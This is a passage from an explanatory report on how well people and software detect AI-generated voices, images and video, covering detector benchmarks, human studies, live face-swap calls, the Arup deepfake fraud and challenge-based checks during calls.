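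Müller and Choong ran a detector of this kind, which combined the speech model wav2vec 2.0 with the classifier AASIST, alongside their listening game. It was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its accuracy fell to about 84% on speech from systems that predict audio tokens and 85% on speech from diffusion systems, which build sound by gradually removing noise. Its training data, a mix of public and internal recordings, may have included some of the synthesizers used in the game, so it may be less accurate overall on new ones. Müller also works for Resemble AI, a company that sells synthetic voices.

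General-purpose AI models are much worse at this. *Human or Machine?* tested nine models that accept audio on its recorded conversations. They averaged 45% accuracy, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, compared with 73% for human listeners. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96% of the real people but only 27% of the conversational systems and 1% of the scripted synthetic dialogues. It usually mistook AI for human, as did the chatbots that caught only three AIs in 98 text tests.

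The researchers then trained one of the weaker models to rate the 18 qualities and added a simple classifier that weighs the ratings. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%. It was also right on 187 of 192 recordings from other collections, including 63 of 64 noisy telephone calls. All of those calls were between real people, so they show that a bad line rarely triggers a false alarm, but not whether the detector would recognise a synthetic voice on one.

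### New synthesizers, phone lines and shifting thresholds

The ASVspoof challenges are the main public competitions for audio detectors. They began as a way to protect speaker verification, such as when a bank checks a customer's identity by comparing voices. A good voice clone has nearly the same speaker representation as the customer's real voice and may pass that check, so the bank also needs a detector for synthetic speech.

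The 2021 challenge included speech sent over telephone and internet-call networks, according to its evaluation plan, *ASVspoof 2021* (2021). These networks use codecs, programs that compress speech by discarding detail that a detector may depend on. The best entry still had an equal error rate of only 1.32%, according to the results paper, also called *ASVspoof 2021* (2021).

Results were weaker in another part of the same challenge, which covered fake audio in general. Entries that had done well on a preliminary set did notably worse in the final test. The organisers took this as a sign that the detectors had overfitted, learning peculiarities of the data they were developed on.

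The next challenge, described in *ASVspoof 5* (2024), was harder. Its real speech came from many people recording under varied conditions, and its organisers included fakes tuned to fool stand-in detectors. According to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024), there were eight kinds of attack in the training data and 16 in the final test, so at least half of the test methods were new to a detector trained only on that data. Detectors that had been among the best in recent years did rather poorly, though most entrants beat them, some by a wide margin.

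Training on a wider range of speech seems to account for much of the difference in detectors' results. In *ASASVIcomtech*, Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024) entered a network trained only on the challenge data and got no noteworthy results. Their results were very competitive when they combined several detectors that used self-supervised speech models, recordings from earlier challenges and additional synthesizers. This fits Müller and Choong's warning that detectors generalise poorly to synthesizers absent from their training data.

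*ASVspoof 5* also drew attention to calibration, which the equal error rate doesn't measure. Researchers calculate the equal error rate at the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error, which they choose after they know which recordings are fake. A bank has to choose its threshold in advance. Suppose a detector has an equal error rate of 1.32%, and a new phone codec shifts the score of every recording, real or fake, two standard deviations toward "synthetic". The detector still separates real from fake equally well, so its equal error rate is unchanged. But under the bell-curve model, it would flag about 41% of real callers at the old threshold.

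One of the challenge's measures, C_llr, penalises this kind of failure. It treats the detector's score as a likelihood ratio (LR), which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the recording were real than if it were fake:

C_llr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over real recordings + average of log₂(1 + LR) over fakes]

A detector that always gives an LR of 1 provides no information and gets a C_llr of 1. Lower scores are better. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, because a fake with an LR of 1,000 adds about 10 to the sum in the second average, while a fake with an LR of 1 adds only 1.

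Even a well-calibrated detector may produce its result too late. Barrington and colleagues point out that most forensic methods analyse recordings afterwards, not calls in progress. Software that checked live calls would have to monitor private conversations, and it would need an extremely low false positive rate because most of the voices would be real.

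## Synthetic images: viewers and detectors

In recent tests, viewers distinguished AI-generated images from real photographs with about 50% to 85% accuracy, depending on the generator, the subject and how the researchers chose the real photographs. Software can do better than people, but many free detectors that are nearly perfect on older test sets are little better than chance on pictures from social media.

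### How generators make pictures

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other: one turns random numbers into a picture, and the other is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs. The first network builds its picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which can leave a faint, regular pattern in the image. GANs work best on a single kind of subject, and many of the older experiments used faces generated by a GAN called StyleGAN2.

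Most later text-to-image programs are diffusion models. During training, developers add noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's description. The result lacks the pattern that a GAN detector relies on, but it may have skin or hair that is too smooth. Some detectors also use the fact that a similar model can reproduce the picture closely.

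*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recorded the visible flaws in 100 faces from each of five generators. Hair merged with skin in more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces, and the skin often had tiny diamond-shaped textures visible only under magnification. More than half of the faces from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 had overly smooth skin. Malformed teeth were fairly common in faces from two of the three GANs but absent from those made by Stable Diffusion and GPT-5. A different person labelled each generator's faces, so small differences between generators may reflect the labellers, although one researcher reviewed all the labels.

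### Faces that look more real than photographs

In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found that people could hardly tell StyleGAN2 faces from real ones and rated the artificial faces more trustworthy, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. A year later, Miller and colleagues reported hyperrealism in faces, meaning that people judged White StyleGAN2 faces to be human more often than they did photographs of White people.

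*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect with StyleGAN3. It compared ordinary viewers with "super-recognizers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Some participants judged one face at a time, and others picked the synthetic face from a pair. Separate groups first had five minutes of training, in which they saw six faces with flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and practised with feedback.

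| Viewers | Training | Synthetic faces caught | Sensitivity (d′) | Correct in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Ordinary | Five minutes | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognizers | None | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognizers | Five minutes | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

Untrained ordinary viewers did worse than chance. Their d′ implies that they called nearly half of the real faces synthetic, but only 31% of the synthetic ones. Training brought them up to chance, so the faces no longer misled them, but they still could not detect fakes. Super-recognizers gained about as much from training as ordinary viewers, which suggests that they had been using something other than visible flaws. Even trained super-recognizers picked the wrong face in more than a third of pairs.

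Miller and colleagues attributed hyperrealism to the averageness of GAN faces. Psychologists describe faces as points in a space whose dimensions are features such as the width of the nose, with the average face at the centre and distinctive faces far from it. A GAN learns from many faces and reproduces what they have in common, so it makes too many faces near the centre. These faces seem familiar because they resemble many that the viewer has seen before, and people take familiarity as a sign that a face is real.

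This explanation may apply only to some generators. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, people who saw faces from a diffusion model judged the real faces real more often and found the artificial ones more distinctive. The faces also came from several racial groups, whereas Miller and colleagues used only White faces. The paper also cites evidence that closeness to the average does not reliably predict how real a synthetic face looks.

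Still, people can learn to treat averageness as a sign that a face may be AI-generated. Amy Dawel of the Australian National University and colleagues told participants that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that this training almost doubled participants' ability to spot AI faces. Its usefulness depends on how accurate they were before training. If they had begun at 31%, like Gray and colleagues' untrained viewers, doubling would take them only to about 62%.

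### Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz

*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a much wider range of pictures. In one week of August 2024, about 12,500 people played Microsoft's online quiz and made about 287,000 judgements, with 15 images per game. The quiz used 350 real photographs, about 700 pictures from diffusion models such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6, and some GAN faces.

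Players were right 62% of the time. They recognised 63% of the AI images and, by subtraction, about 59% of the real ones, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.6. About 68% of the images they saw were AI-generated, so a player who always answered "AI" would have beaten the average. Players did best with pictures of people (about 65%) and worst with landscapes, city views and abstract scenes (about 59%), according to Mynavi News (2025).

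Players mistook GAN faces and inpainted photographs for real images more than half the time. GANs were by then an old technique. Roca and colleagues suggest that GAN faces look like amateur snapshots because the networks learned from such pictures, while players had come to associate AI with a glossy studio style. In inpainting, a diffusion model replaces one object in a real photograph, so most of the picture is genuine. These results can't be used to rank the generators, because the researchers chose a mixture of easy and hard images and didn't balance it across generators.

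The three images that players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of players thought a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan was real. Unusual light and a fast shutter make a helicopter's rotor blades seem frozen in it. Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025) describes another experiment, in which people judged about five in six images correctly and did better the longer they looked. The quiz players may not have looked for long.

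### Newer image models

Results for newer generators conflict. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54%. Yet in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested 1,664 people, who were right 85% of the time about portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025.

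Kim and Kim's task was probably easier. All their real portraits came from one collection of Flickr photographs, and the AI portraits were copies of those photographs made by only two generators. Participants also had four practice trials with feedback, so they could have learned how these generators' portraits differ from Flickr photographs without being able to recognise AI images in general. The participants were also volunteers and may have been unusually interested in the subject.

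Accuracy fell with age, from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. The decline was steeper on phones than on computers, but few older people took the test on a computer, so the comparison between devices is less certain for them.

Guo and colleagues tested 524 people on faces from five generators, ranging from StyleGAN2 to GPT-5, and found that faces from newer models were not always harder to detect. This fits the quiz result for GAN faces. Das's figures may show a steadier decline because they start with early Midjourney, a general-purpose generator, rather than GANs specialised in faces.

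Specialist knowledge did not help viewers in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*. The study used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to forge pictures of tumours and western blots (which show the proteins in a sample as dark bands) in ways that could have changed a study's conclusions. Twenty-four reviewers with PhD-level expertise were right 50.5% of the time, and the best commercial detector had an AUC of only 0.79. A western blot has no face or hands and little natural texture, so it may give viewers few clues.

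People who think they are good at spotting AI portraits are often somewhat better at it. Among Kim and Kim's participants, self-rated confidence correlated with accuracy at 0.41 on phones and 0.27 on computers. These correlations compare people with one another, so they don't show whether someone is more likely to be right about a picture when they feel certain about it. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites earlier work on deepfake faces in which confidence poorly predicted correctness. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people become overconfident because they remember the fakes they caught and never learn about many of the ones they missed.

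### Whether to check the hands, text and lighting

A hand with six fingers or a shop sign in meaningless letters is still good evidence that a picture is AI-generated, but normal hands and readable text are no longer evidence that it is real. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* says distorted fingers, unnatural eyes and similar flaws have largely disappeared.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the portrait experiment in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Participants had ticked the cues they used. Of nine visual cues, only texture was associated with higher accuracy, by about four percentage points. People who relied on the eyes or on abnormal text did worse than others, though text may be more useful in street scenes than in portraits.

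Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which written advice about flaws produced no significant improvement. Examples seem to work better than lists of tips. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 AI images and seven real ones. It covered anatomy, texture, text, lighting and reflections, and objects that could not work. The analysts' accuracy rose from 72% to 81%, mainly because they mistook fewer real photographs for AI images.

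This result is encouraging because training made people more suspicious of real images in most earlier studies. But the 95% interval for the overall gain is wide, from about 3 to 15 points. All the analysts took the lesson, judging 40 images before it and another 40 after. The researchers swapped the two sets between groups, so easier images can't explain the gain, but practice could. The images came from 2024 or earlier, so a lesson based on them may not suit newer generators.

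Guo and colleagues' participants also improved after training, and generally gained more when the training covered the generator they were tested on. The 342 who returned five months later showed no significant decline. Training on a specific generator is useful to someone who often sees its images, but most people don't know which program made a suspicious picture.

When a picture has no visible flaw, checking facts outside it may be the only way to tell whether it is real. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues recount that the operator, Network Rail, halted trains until it could inspect the bridge, and 32 services ran late.

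### Asking a chatbot

Kim, Kim and colleagues gave 19 chatbots that accept images the portraits from the human experiment, after four labelled examples. In June 2026, the best of the 14 models then available scored about 87%, the same level as people in their twenties. Four weeks later, OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Its sensitivity (d′) was 3.13, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties.

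Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an even higher d′ of 3.41 and detected all 132 AI portraits, but it labeled 23% of the real ones as AI. Its accuracy, weighted equally between real and AI portraits, was 89%. Under the bell-curve model, a threshold favoring neither answer would have raised that to about 96%. Other models were much more biased toward one answer. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 87% of the pictures as AI, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick detected only 9% of ChatGPT's portraits.

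Models also changed their verdict at least once on about a quarter of the portraits across six runs with different labelled examples, partly because of ordinary random variation. Their explanations were not much help either. When models described a portrait as too smooth, they mostly judged it to be AI-generated, whether or not it was. Their accuracy in these cases was therefore 24 points higher than usual for AI-generated portraits but 78 points lower for real ones.

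The portraits had been online since August 2025, and the human study's later data release showed which ones were real, so some models may have been trained on the answers. That could have inflated the best scores. Pictures from other generators would be a fairer test.

### What image detectors measure

Dedicated detectors look for several kinds of evidence. The oldest ones for GAN images use frequency artefacts. A GAN enlarges an image in steps, which leave a regular pattern. When software breaks the picture down into waves, from slow changes in brightness to fine detail, this pattern appears as unusual peaks at particular frequencies. *ADRD* notes that such detectors became much less effective when diffusion models spread.

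A method called DIRE was designed for diffusion models. It uses one to turn a picture, x, into noise and then to rebuild it as a new picture, x̂. The detector examines the difference at every pixel:

reconstruction error = |x − x̂|

A picture from a diffusion model usually changes little when rebuilt this way, because the model can easily produce pictures of that kind. A photograph changes more because it contains detail that the model would not have generated. The method works less well on pictures from a very different generator.

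Other detectors start with a network such as CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers that describe its content and style, and a small classifier learns which lists belong to AI images. A detector that uses these general features may work better on images from a new generator than one that looks for a particular flaw.

Investigators can also look for the fingerprint of a camera. The pixels in a sensor differ slightly in their response to light, so a photograph, I, is approximately:

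I = I₀ + I₀K + random noise

Here I₀ is the picture a perfect sensor would record and K is the fixed pattern of the camera's actual sensor. An investigator can estimate K by averaging the noise from many photographs taken by one camera, then compare the estimate with the noise in a disputed picture. A match is good evidence that the picture came from that camera, but a missing match proves little, because the picture may come from another camera or have lost the pattern in editing.

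Geometric checks use shadows and perspective rather than fine pixel detail. If one lamp or the sun lights a scene, straight lines drawn from points on the shadows through the matching points on the objects should meet at the light source's position in the image plane, or run parallel. The images of parallel edges, such as the two sides of a straight road, should meet at one vanishing point. An image generator does not calculate these lines and may get them wrong in a way that few viewers notice. But the check needs clear shadows or straight edges, and a picture that passes it can still be synthetic.

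### Deepfake-Eval-2024

Detectors often do far worse on material from outside the collections used to develop them. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference with material that circulated in 2024, most of it from people who sent suspicious items to the fact-checking site TrueMedia.org or flagged them on X. The collection has 1,975 images, 56.5 hours of audio and 45 hours of video, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. All the images and videos contain photorealistic faces.

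Seven people labelled the items by searching for the original source, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI. They excluded anything they could not settle. When the team's leader rechecked a sample of the images, 9% of the labels differed, but none switched between real and fake.

The researchers tested three open-source detectors for each medium and 22 commercial ones. The table gives the range of AUCs for the open-source detectors and the results of a leading commercial one:

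| Medium | Open-source AUC, older test sets | Open-source AUC, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Commercial AUC | Commercial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.79 | 78% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 45% for images, 48% for audio and 50% for video, although the published video scores imply about 41%. A detector whose AUC falls by half from a perfect 1.0 does no better than guessing. The CLIP-based image detector labelled 99% of the real images fake. It still had the best F1 score of the three, 0.77, because F1 measures how well a detector finds fakes and most of the images were fake.

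The researchers then retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The best audio detector reached 86% accuracy and the best video detector 75%, close to the accuracy of the commercial detectors. The image detectors improved little, probably because there were too few images to learn from. Even after retraining, accuracy was still about 9 points lower on images with text laid over them and 18 points lower on audio clips with background music, which makers of deepfakes often add.

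The commercial image detector rarely flagged a real picture as fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Another was slightly more accurate, at 86%, and missed 21%. Microsoft's detector scored over 95% on the images in the company's own quiz. Those images came straight from known generators, while people sent TrueMedia.org pictures they already found hard to judge.

The labelling may have inflated some detectors' scores. The team labelled an untraceable audio recording fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed, which favours commercial audio detectors. An untraceable image generally needed three visible signs of AI to count as fake, so the most convincing forgeries may have been excluded. The collection is now two years old, so it is better evidence of how badly detectors can transfer than of how any current product performs.

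### Compression, resizing and unseen generators

Social media sites routinely compress and resize uploaded pictures. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and rounds off fine detail, which may include the traces a detector needs. It also adds a regular pattern. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels and shifts any remaining frequency peaks. Kamali and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes, along with cropping and blurring, sharply reduced detectors' accuracy. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a newer benchmark from the identity-checking company Sumsub, in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors.

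Developers can train a detector on compressed and resized copies, but not on images from generators that do not exist yet. A detector trained on GAN images often misses diffusion images. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the performance of leading detectors falls towards chance on Chameleon, a set of AI images chosen because they deceive people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* that existing detectors also lost accuracy on images from two recent generators, GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2. Their own detector was more stable, though they designed it alongside the benchmark.

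*DIFC-Net* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for a detector that examines how a picture changes during reconstruction. Its average AUC was 0.90 on diffusion models not in its training data. But under the bell-curve model, a detector with that AUC would catch only about 31% of AI images at a false positive rate of 1%.

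## Video and live calls that combine face, voice and conversation

In tests of recent AI video, viewers have correctly judged whether a clip was real about 55% to 66% of the time. AI avatars on live calls still seem easier to recognise, though the evidence is weaker. Fraudsters have nonetheless stolen millions using deepfakes of colleagues, partly because a matching face and voice are more persuasive than either alone.

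### How extra channels help and hurt a fake

Someone faking a video call has to get the face, the voice and the conversation right and keep them consistent with each other. The lips must close for a "b" or a "p", and a cheerful expression during bad news looks odd even if the face and voice are flawless.

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) measured how faults in a synthetic face and voice add up in *Is Seeing Believing?* In 2023 they showed Americans one of four versions of a seven-minute talk about viruses and asked whether the video had been digitally altered. Of those who saw the untouched recording, 14% said yes, compared with 32% when only the voice was synthetic, 42% when only the face was, and 54% when both were. If viewers notice a bad face and a bad voice independently, the expected figure for both, calculated from the other three, is also 54%. The match is this close partly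 by luck, since about 90 people saw each version.

A mismatch between picture and sound can also make viewers suspicious when both are real. In another experiment, Wegmann and colleagues delayed the sound by one second, and the share of viewers who thought the video had been altered rose from 10% to 41%.

People may not check the face and the voice separately. Someone who recognises a colleague's face has less reason to examine the voice, and the familiar voice then seems to confirm the face. Wegmann and colleagues cite research in which being familiar with the person on screen, or liking them, swayed viewers' judgement. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, crowd workers rarely mistook real videos for fakes but missed many manipulated ones. Pooling ten verdicts per video did not help with the fakes that most people missed.

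### Recorded clips and live face replacement

A forger can generate a clip in advance or alter the picture from a live camera. Text-to-video models make a clip from a written description and must keep its frames consistent. Google's Veo 3 also generates background sound and lip-synced speech, according to *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025).

Most such models are too slow for a conversation. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) generated five-second clips with three open models on a powerful data-centre processor. Each clip took about 3 minutes with the fastest model and 33 with the slowest. But speed depends heavily on the model and picture size. Sarfraz and colleagues describe an earlier system that makes five seconds of smaller video in two seconds.

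Fraudsters can use face-swapping software on live calls. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested such software on an ordinary high-end graphics card. As a person talks on camera, the software finds their face in every frame, generates the target's face with the same pose and expression, and blends it into the picture. A virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a webcam, sends the result to the call. One of the tools they tested, DeepFaceLive, needs a model trained on the target, although people share ready-made models of public figures. Another, FaceFusion, needs only a few photographs.

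Voice-conversion software can change the speaker's voice during a live face swap. If converting the voice takes longer than swapping the face, the sound lags behind the lips unless the fraudster delays the video to match.

Live face swaps may flicker or show a seam at the edge of the face, and the likeness can weaken when the head turns far to one side. The software may also draw the new face over a hand or other object that passes in front. FaceFusion has an optional mask that detects the hand and keeps it visible, so this fault, once a reliable sign of a swap, is disappearing.

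A fully synthetic caller needs no human performer, because a language model writes the replies, a synthesizer speaks them and another program animates a face to match. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) lists VASA-1 among the systems that can animate a face from sound in real time, with control over gaze and emotion. But each program adds delay, and a face animated only from the synthetic caller's own speech cannot nod at the right moment while the other person is talking.

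### What viewers make of recent generated video

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes such as cooking, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Sarfraz and colleagues showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film, historical and natural scenes. Shykula and colleagues used silent five-second clips of a single person speaking. In the largest study, *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of nearly 18,000 videos. They could also answer "uncertain", which did not count as correct.

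| Videos | AI clips caught | Real clips recognised | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, three generators | 62% | 63% | 0.66 |
| Film, history and nature, Veo 3 only | 43% | 64% | 0.18 |
| People speaking, seven generators | 53% | 76% | 0.77 |
| Crisis events, nine generators | 60% | 72% | not comparable |

The second and third d′ values are calculated from the published rates. The low value for Veo 3 is based on only six AI clips, each the best of several attempts. The same viewers correctly identified 79% of the clips that a different program had made by animating a still picture. They also mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI, so a beautiful landscape alone can make some people suspicious.

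The subtitle of *DF26*, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", overstates its result. Viewers' d′ of 0.77 was well above zero, and they still recognised three-quarters of the real clips. But the newer fakes were clearly harder to spot than those in two collections made mostly with face swaps and talking-face software, where people in the same study caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

Silent clips leave out the voice, and listeners' sensitivity to good voice clones is about 0.7. If the clues in the picture and the sound were independent, the two sensitivities would combine like the sides of a right triangle:

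d′ = √(0.66² + 0.70²) ≈ 0.96

A viewer with no bias towards either answer would then be right about 68% of the time, compared with 63% from the picture alone. A mismatch between lips and sound could raise that figure, and a familiar face could lower it.

Viewers do better when they can compare a fake with the original. *Avatar V* (2026) presents a system that imitates a particular person on video. In the developers' own test, annotators shown a generated clip beside a real recording picked the real one 77.8% of the time. Under the bell-curve model, the same annotators would label only about 71% of single clips correctly.

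*Reality Perception Gap* (2026) found that expertise did not help. On the same 22 clips, 212 undergraduates were right 55% of the time and 13 AI specialists 52%. The specialists caught fewer of the fakes (33% against 46%), but their scores imply that they recognised more of the real clips. They may have been more inclined to judge any clip real, though 13 people are too few to be sure.

Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of Xue and colleagues' participants were right 45% of the time but felt 62% certain on average, while the most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and felt only 67% certain. Chance exaggerates this contrast. Each person judged 18 clips, so even the scores of equally skilled people would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 14 observed. Even so, people who felt surer than their accuracy justified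 were more willing to share the videos with family or friends.

### Live conversation with an avatar

No controlled three-party test of AI avatars on live video seems to exist. The closest experiment is in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* by Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), who put 200 people on video calls with avatars from the companies HeyGen and Tavus to chat, plan a party, invent a story or hold a job interview. The researchers instructed the avatars to present themselves as human, and participants did not know they would meet an AI. The two sides talked for about 13 minutes in total.

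Afterwards the researchers told participants that the other party had been an AI and asked how long they had taken to realise it. Of the participants, 80.5% said less than ten seconds, 13% said 10 to 30 seconds, and 1% said they had never realised.

These figures probably overstate how well people can spot an avatar. People can easily claim "I knew at once" after hearing the answer, and no participant had a human partner whom they might have wrongly accused. One participant chose "over five minutes" but wrote that the mouth had given the avatar away "from the very beginning". Another, who never realised, said that glitches early in the call had been distracting. On a bad connection, people may excuse faults that should make them suspicious.

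Still, these avatars had obvious weaknesses. Participants most often mentioned unnatural movement (18% of responses), the voice (16%) and facial expressions (11%), and about 10% mentioned lips that did not match the sound. The avatars took an average of 3.79 seconds to reply, many times the usual gap between turns in human conversation. They also said 46% more words than the humans in the same speaking time and rarely hesitated.

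Detection software worked better on the words than on the face. The best text detector had an equal error rate of 8% on the HeyGen calls, compared with 23% for the best audio detector and 33% for the best video detector. The same text detector had an equal error rate of 23% on the Tavus calls. Binoculars, another text detector, was no better than guessing on either set of calls.

An AI researcher writing in Fortune (2025) expected entire call participants to be synthesized in real time in 2026. The avatars in this experiment already were, but they weren't convincing. They ran on fairly weak language models, and none used the newer voice systems that listen and speak at the same time. No AI passed the speech-only test *Human or Machine?* either, which also predates those systems.

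### The Arup fraud

In early 2024, fraudsters used a video conference to steal HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the engineering company Arup. A finance employee in Hong Kong had received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction". According to HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), the employee suspected phishing at first.

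The employee stopped doubting after a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues looked and sounded right. A Hong Kong police officer, Baron Chan, later said that everyone on the call except the employee was fake. Business Insider India reports that the fraudsters had worked from public video and audio recordings. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud about a week later on contacting headquarters.

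The employee rightly distrusted the email but checked it on a call that the same fraudsters had arranged. Each familiar colleague seemed to provide independent confirmation, but one gang controlled them all. Chan also thought the presence of several senior people had put subtle pressure on the employee, according to Tech Monitor.

*Shaking the Fake* (2024) and other papers cite the Arup case as an example of real-time deepfakes. Chan believed instead that the gang had downloaded videos in advance and added fake voices. If so, the figures on screen could not have reacted to anything unexpected, and asking one of them to wave might have exposed the fraud.

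A newer case suggests that fraudsters need not fake a whole meeting. On November 5, 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three men accused of using AI imitations of chief executives and the names of real lawyers to take about $129 million from companies. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an October 2024 email to an employee of a New York investment bank, purportedly from the bank's chief executive. The email came with a non-disclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call. Prosecutors have not yet proved the allegations in court, and the AI imitations may have been only cloned voices.

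The lawyer, like the colleagues at Arup, makes the request look independently confirmed. A supposed lawyer also deceived the chairman of an Italian bank in a messaging scam that cost nearly €100 million, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*.

### Detectors for lips, pulse and identity

A detector can compare sound with lip movement using two neural networks. One turns a fraction of a second of sound into a list of numbers, and the other does the same with pictures of the mouth from the same moment. Developers train them on real videos until sound and pictures that belong together produce similar lists. A large gap between the lists suggests that someone has replaced the voice or animated the face. This could work well on old footage with a new voice, as in Chan's theory of the Arup call. It should work less well on a generator that produces speech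 and lip movements together. A poor connection or a dubbed film can also cause a false alarm.

Other detectors look for a pulse. Each heartbeat slightly changes the amount of blood in the skin and therefore its colour, which a camera can record even though people cannot see it. An animated face may lack this rhythm. Harrag and Aldwairi (2026), in *Complementary rPPG-Derived and Lip-Region Frequency Cues for Talking-Face Deepfake Detection*, tested a pulse detector on talking faces from seven programs, alongside one that looks for unusual texture around the lips in a single frame and ignores the sound:

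| Detector | AUC, familiar programs | AUC, program left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse signal | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Lip texture | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Under the bell-curve model, at a false positive rate of 1%, the combined detector would catch about 28% of fakes from familiar programs and about 13% of fakes from a new program. All three detectors performed close to chance on one of the seven programs when it was new to them.

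The "pulse" may not come from the heart. Harrag and Aldwairi do not claim that it does, and they note that the real videos ran at 30 frames per second and the fakes at 24 or 25, which could have helped the detector. Face swaps are another problem because they can preserve the colour changes of the real person underneath.

Detectors that rely on the picture alone have not kept up with new generators. Shykula and colleagues took nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces and tested them on new clips. The best had an AUC of 0.70. Another fell from 0.94 on a collection of face swaps and talking faces to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Compression also makes detection harder, since *Reality Perception Gap* found that processing on video platforms removed much of the fine detail that some detectors use.

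A company worried about one executive being impersonated can instead compare a video with genuine footage of that person. Such a detector might learn how the executive's head moves during a smile, or the shape and texture of the face. *CUPID* (2026) takes the second approach and builds a flattened map of the face's surface. A real stranger would also fail this check, which is useful for verifying who is calling. However, *CUPID*'s accuracy scores are best-case figures because they use the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

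Eye movements are another possible clue. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) estimates which part of the screen a caller is looking at. Participants first followed a red dot around the screen to calibrate the software, a step a fraudster might refuse.

### Challenges during the call

The person who receives a call can try to make a deepfake fail. *DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed asking a suspicious caller to do something that live deepfake software handles badly. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed the idea for voice calls and added checks that the caller performs the task and that the voice still belongs to the same person while they do. Without the second check, a fraudster could briefly switch the software off to perform the task.

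Firc and colleagues tested the method on video with six volunteers, who recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with a live face swap. Each volunteer held still for two seconds and then followed random instructions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering an eye. The detector's AUC was 0.878 while they held still and 0.988 over all the gestures. Under the bell-curve model, at a false positive rate of 1%, this corresponds to catching about 25% of swaps while they held still and 81% over all the gestures.

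The gestures may not account for all of the improvement, because they gave the detector at least five stretches of video to average instead of one two-second stretch, and the extra footage alone could have raised the score. Among the simple single gestures, turning the head gave the highest scores, but the gains were too uncertain to rank the gestures. Covering the face made FaceFusion deepfakes harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.910 for holding still, probably because of the program's hand mask. The common advice to ask a caller to pass a hand in front of their face is therefore out of date for at least one free program.

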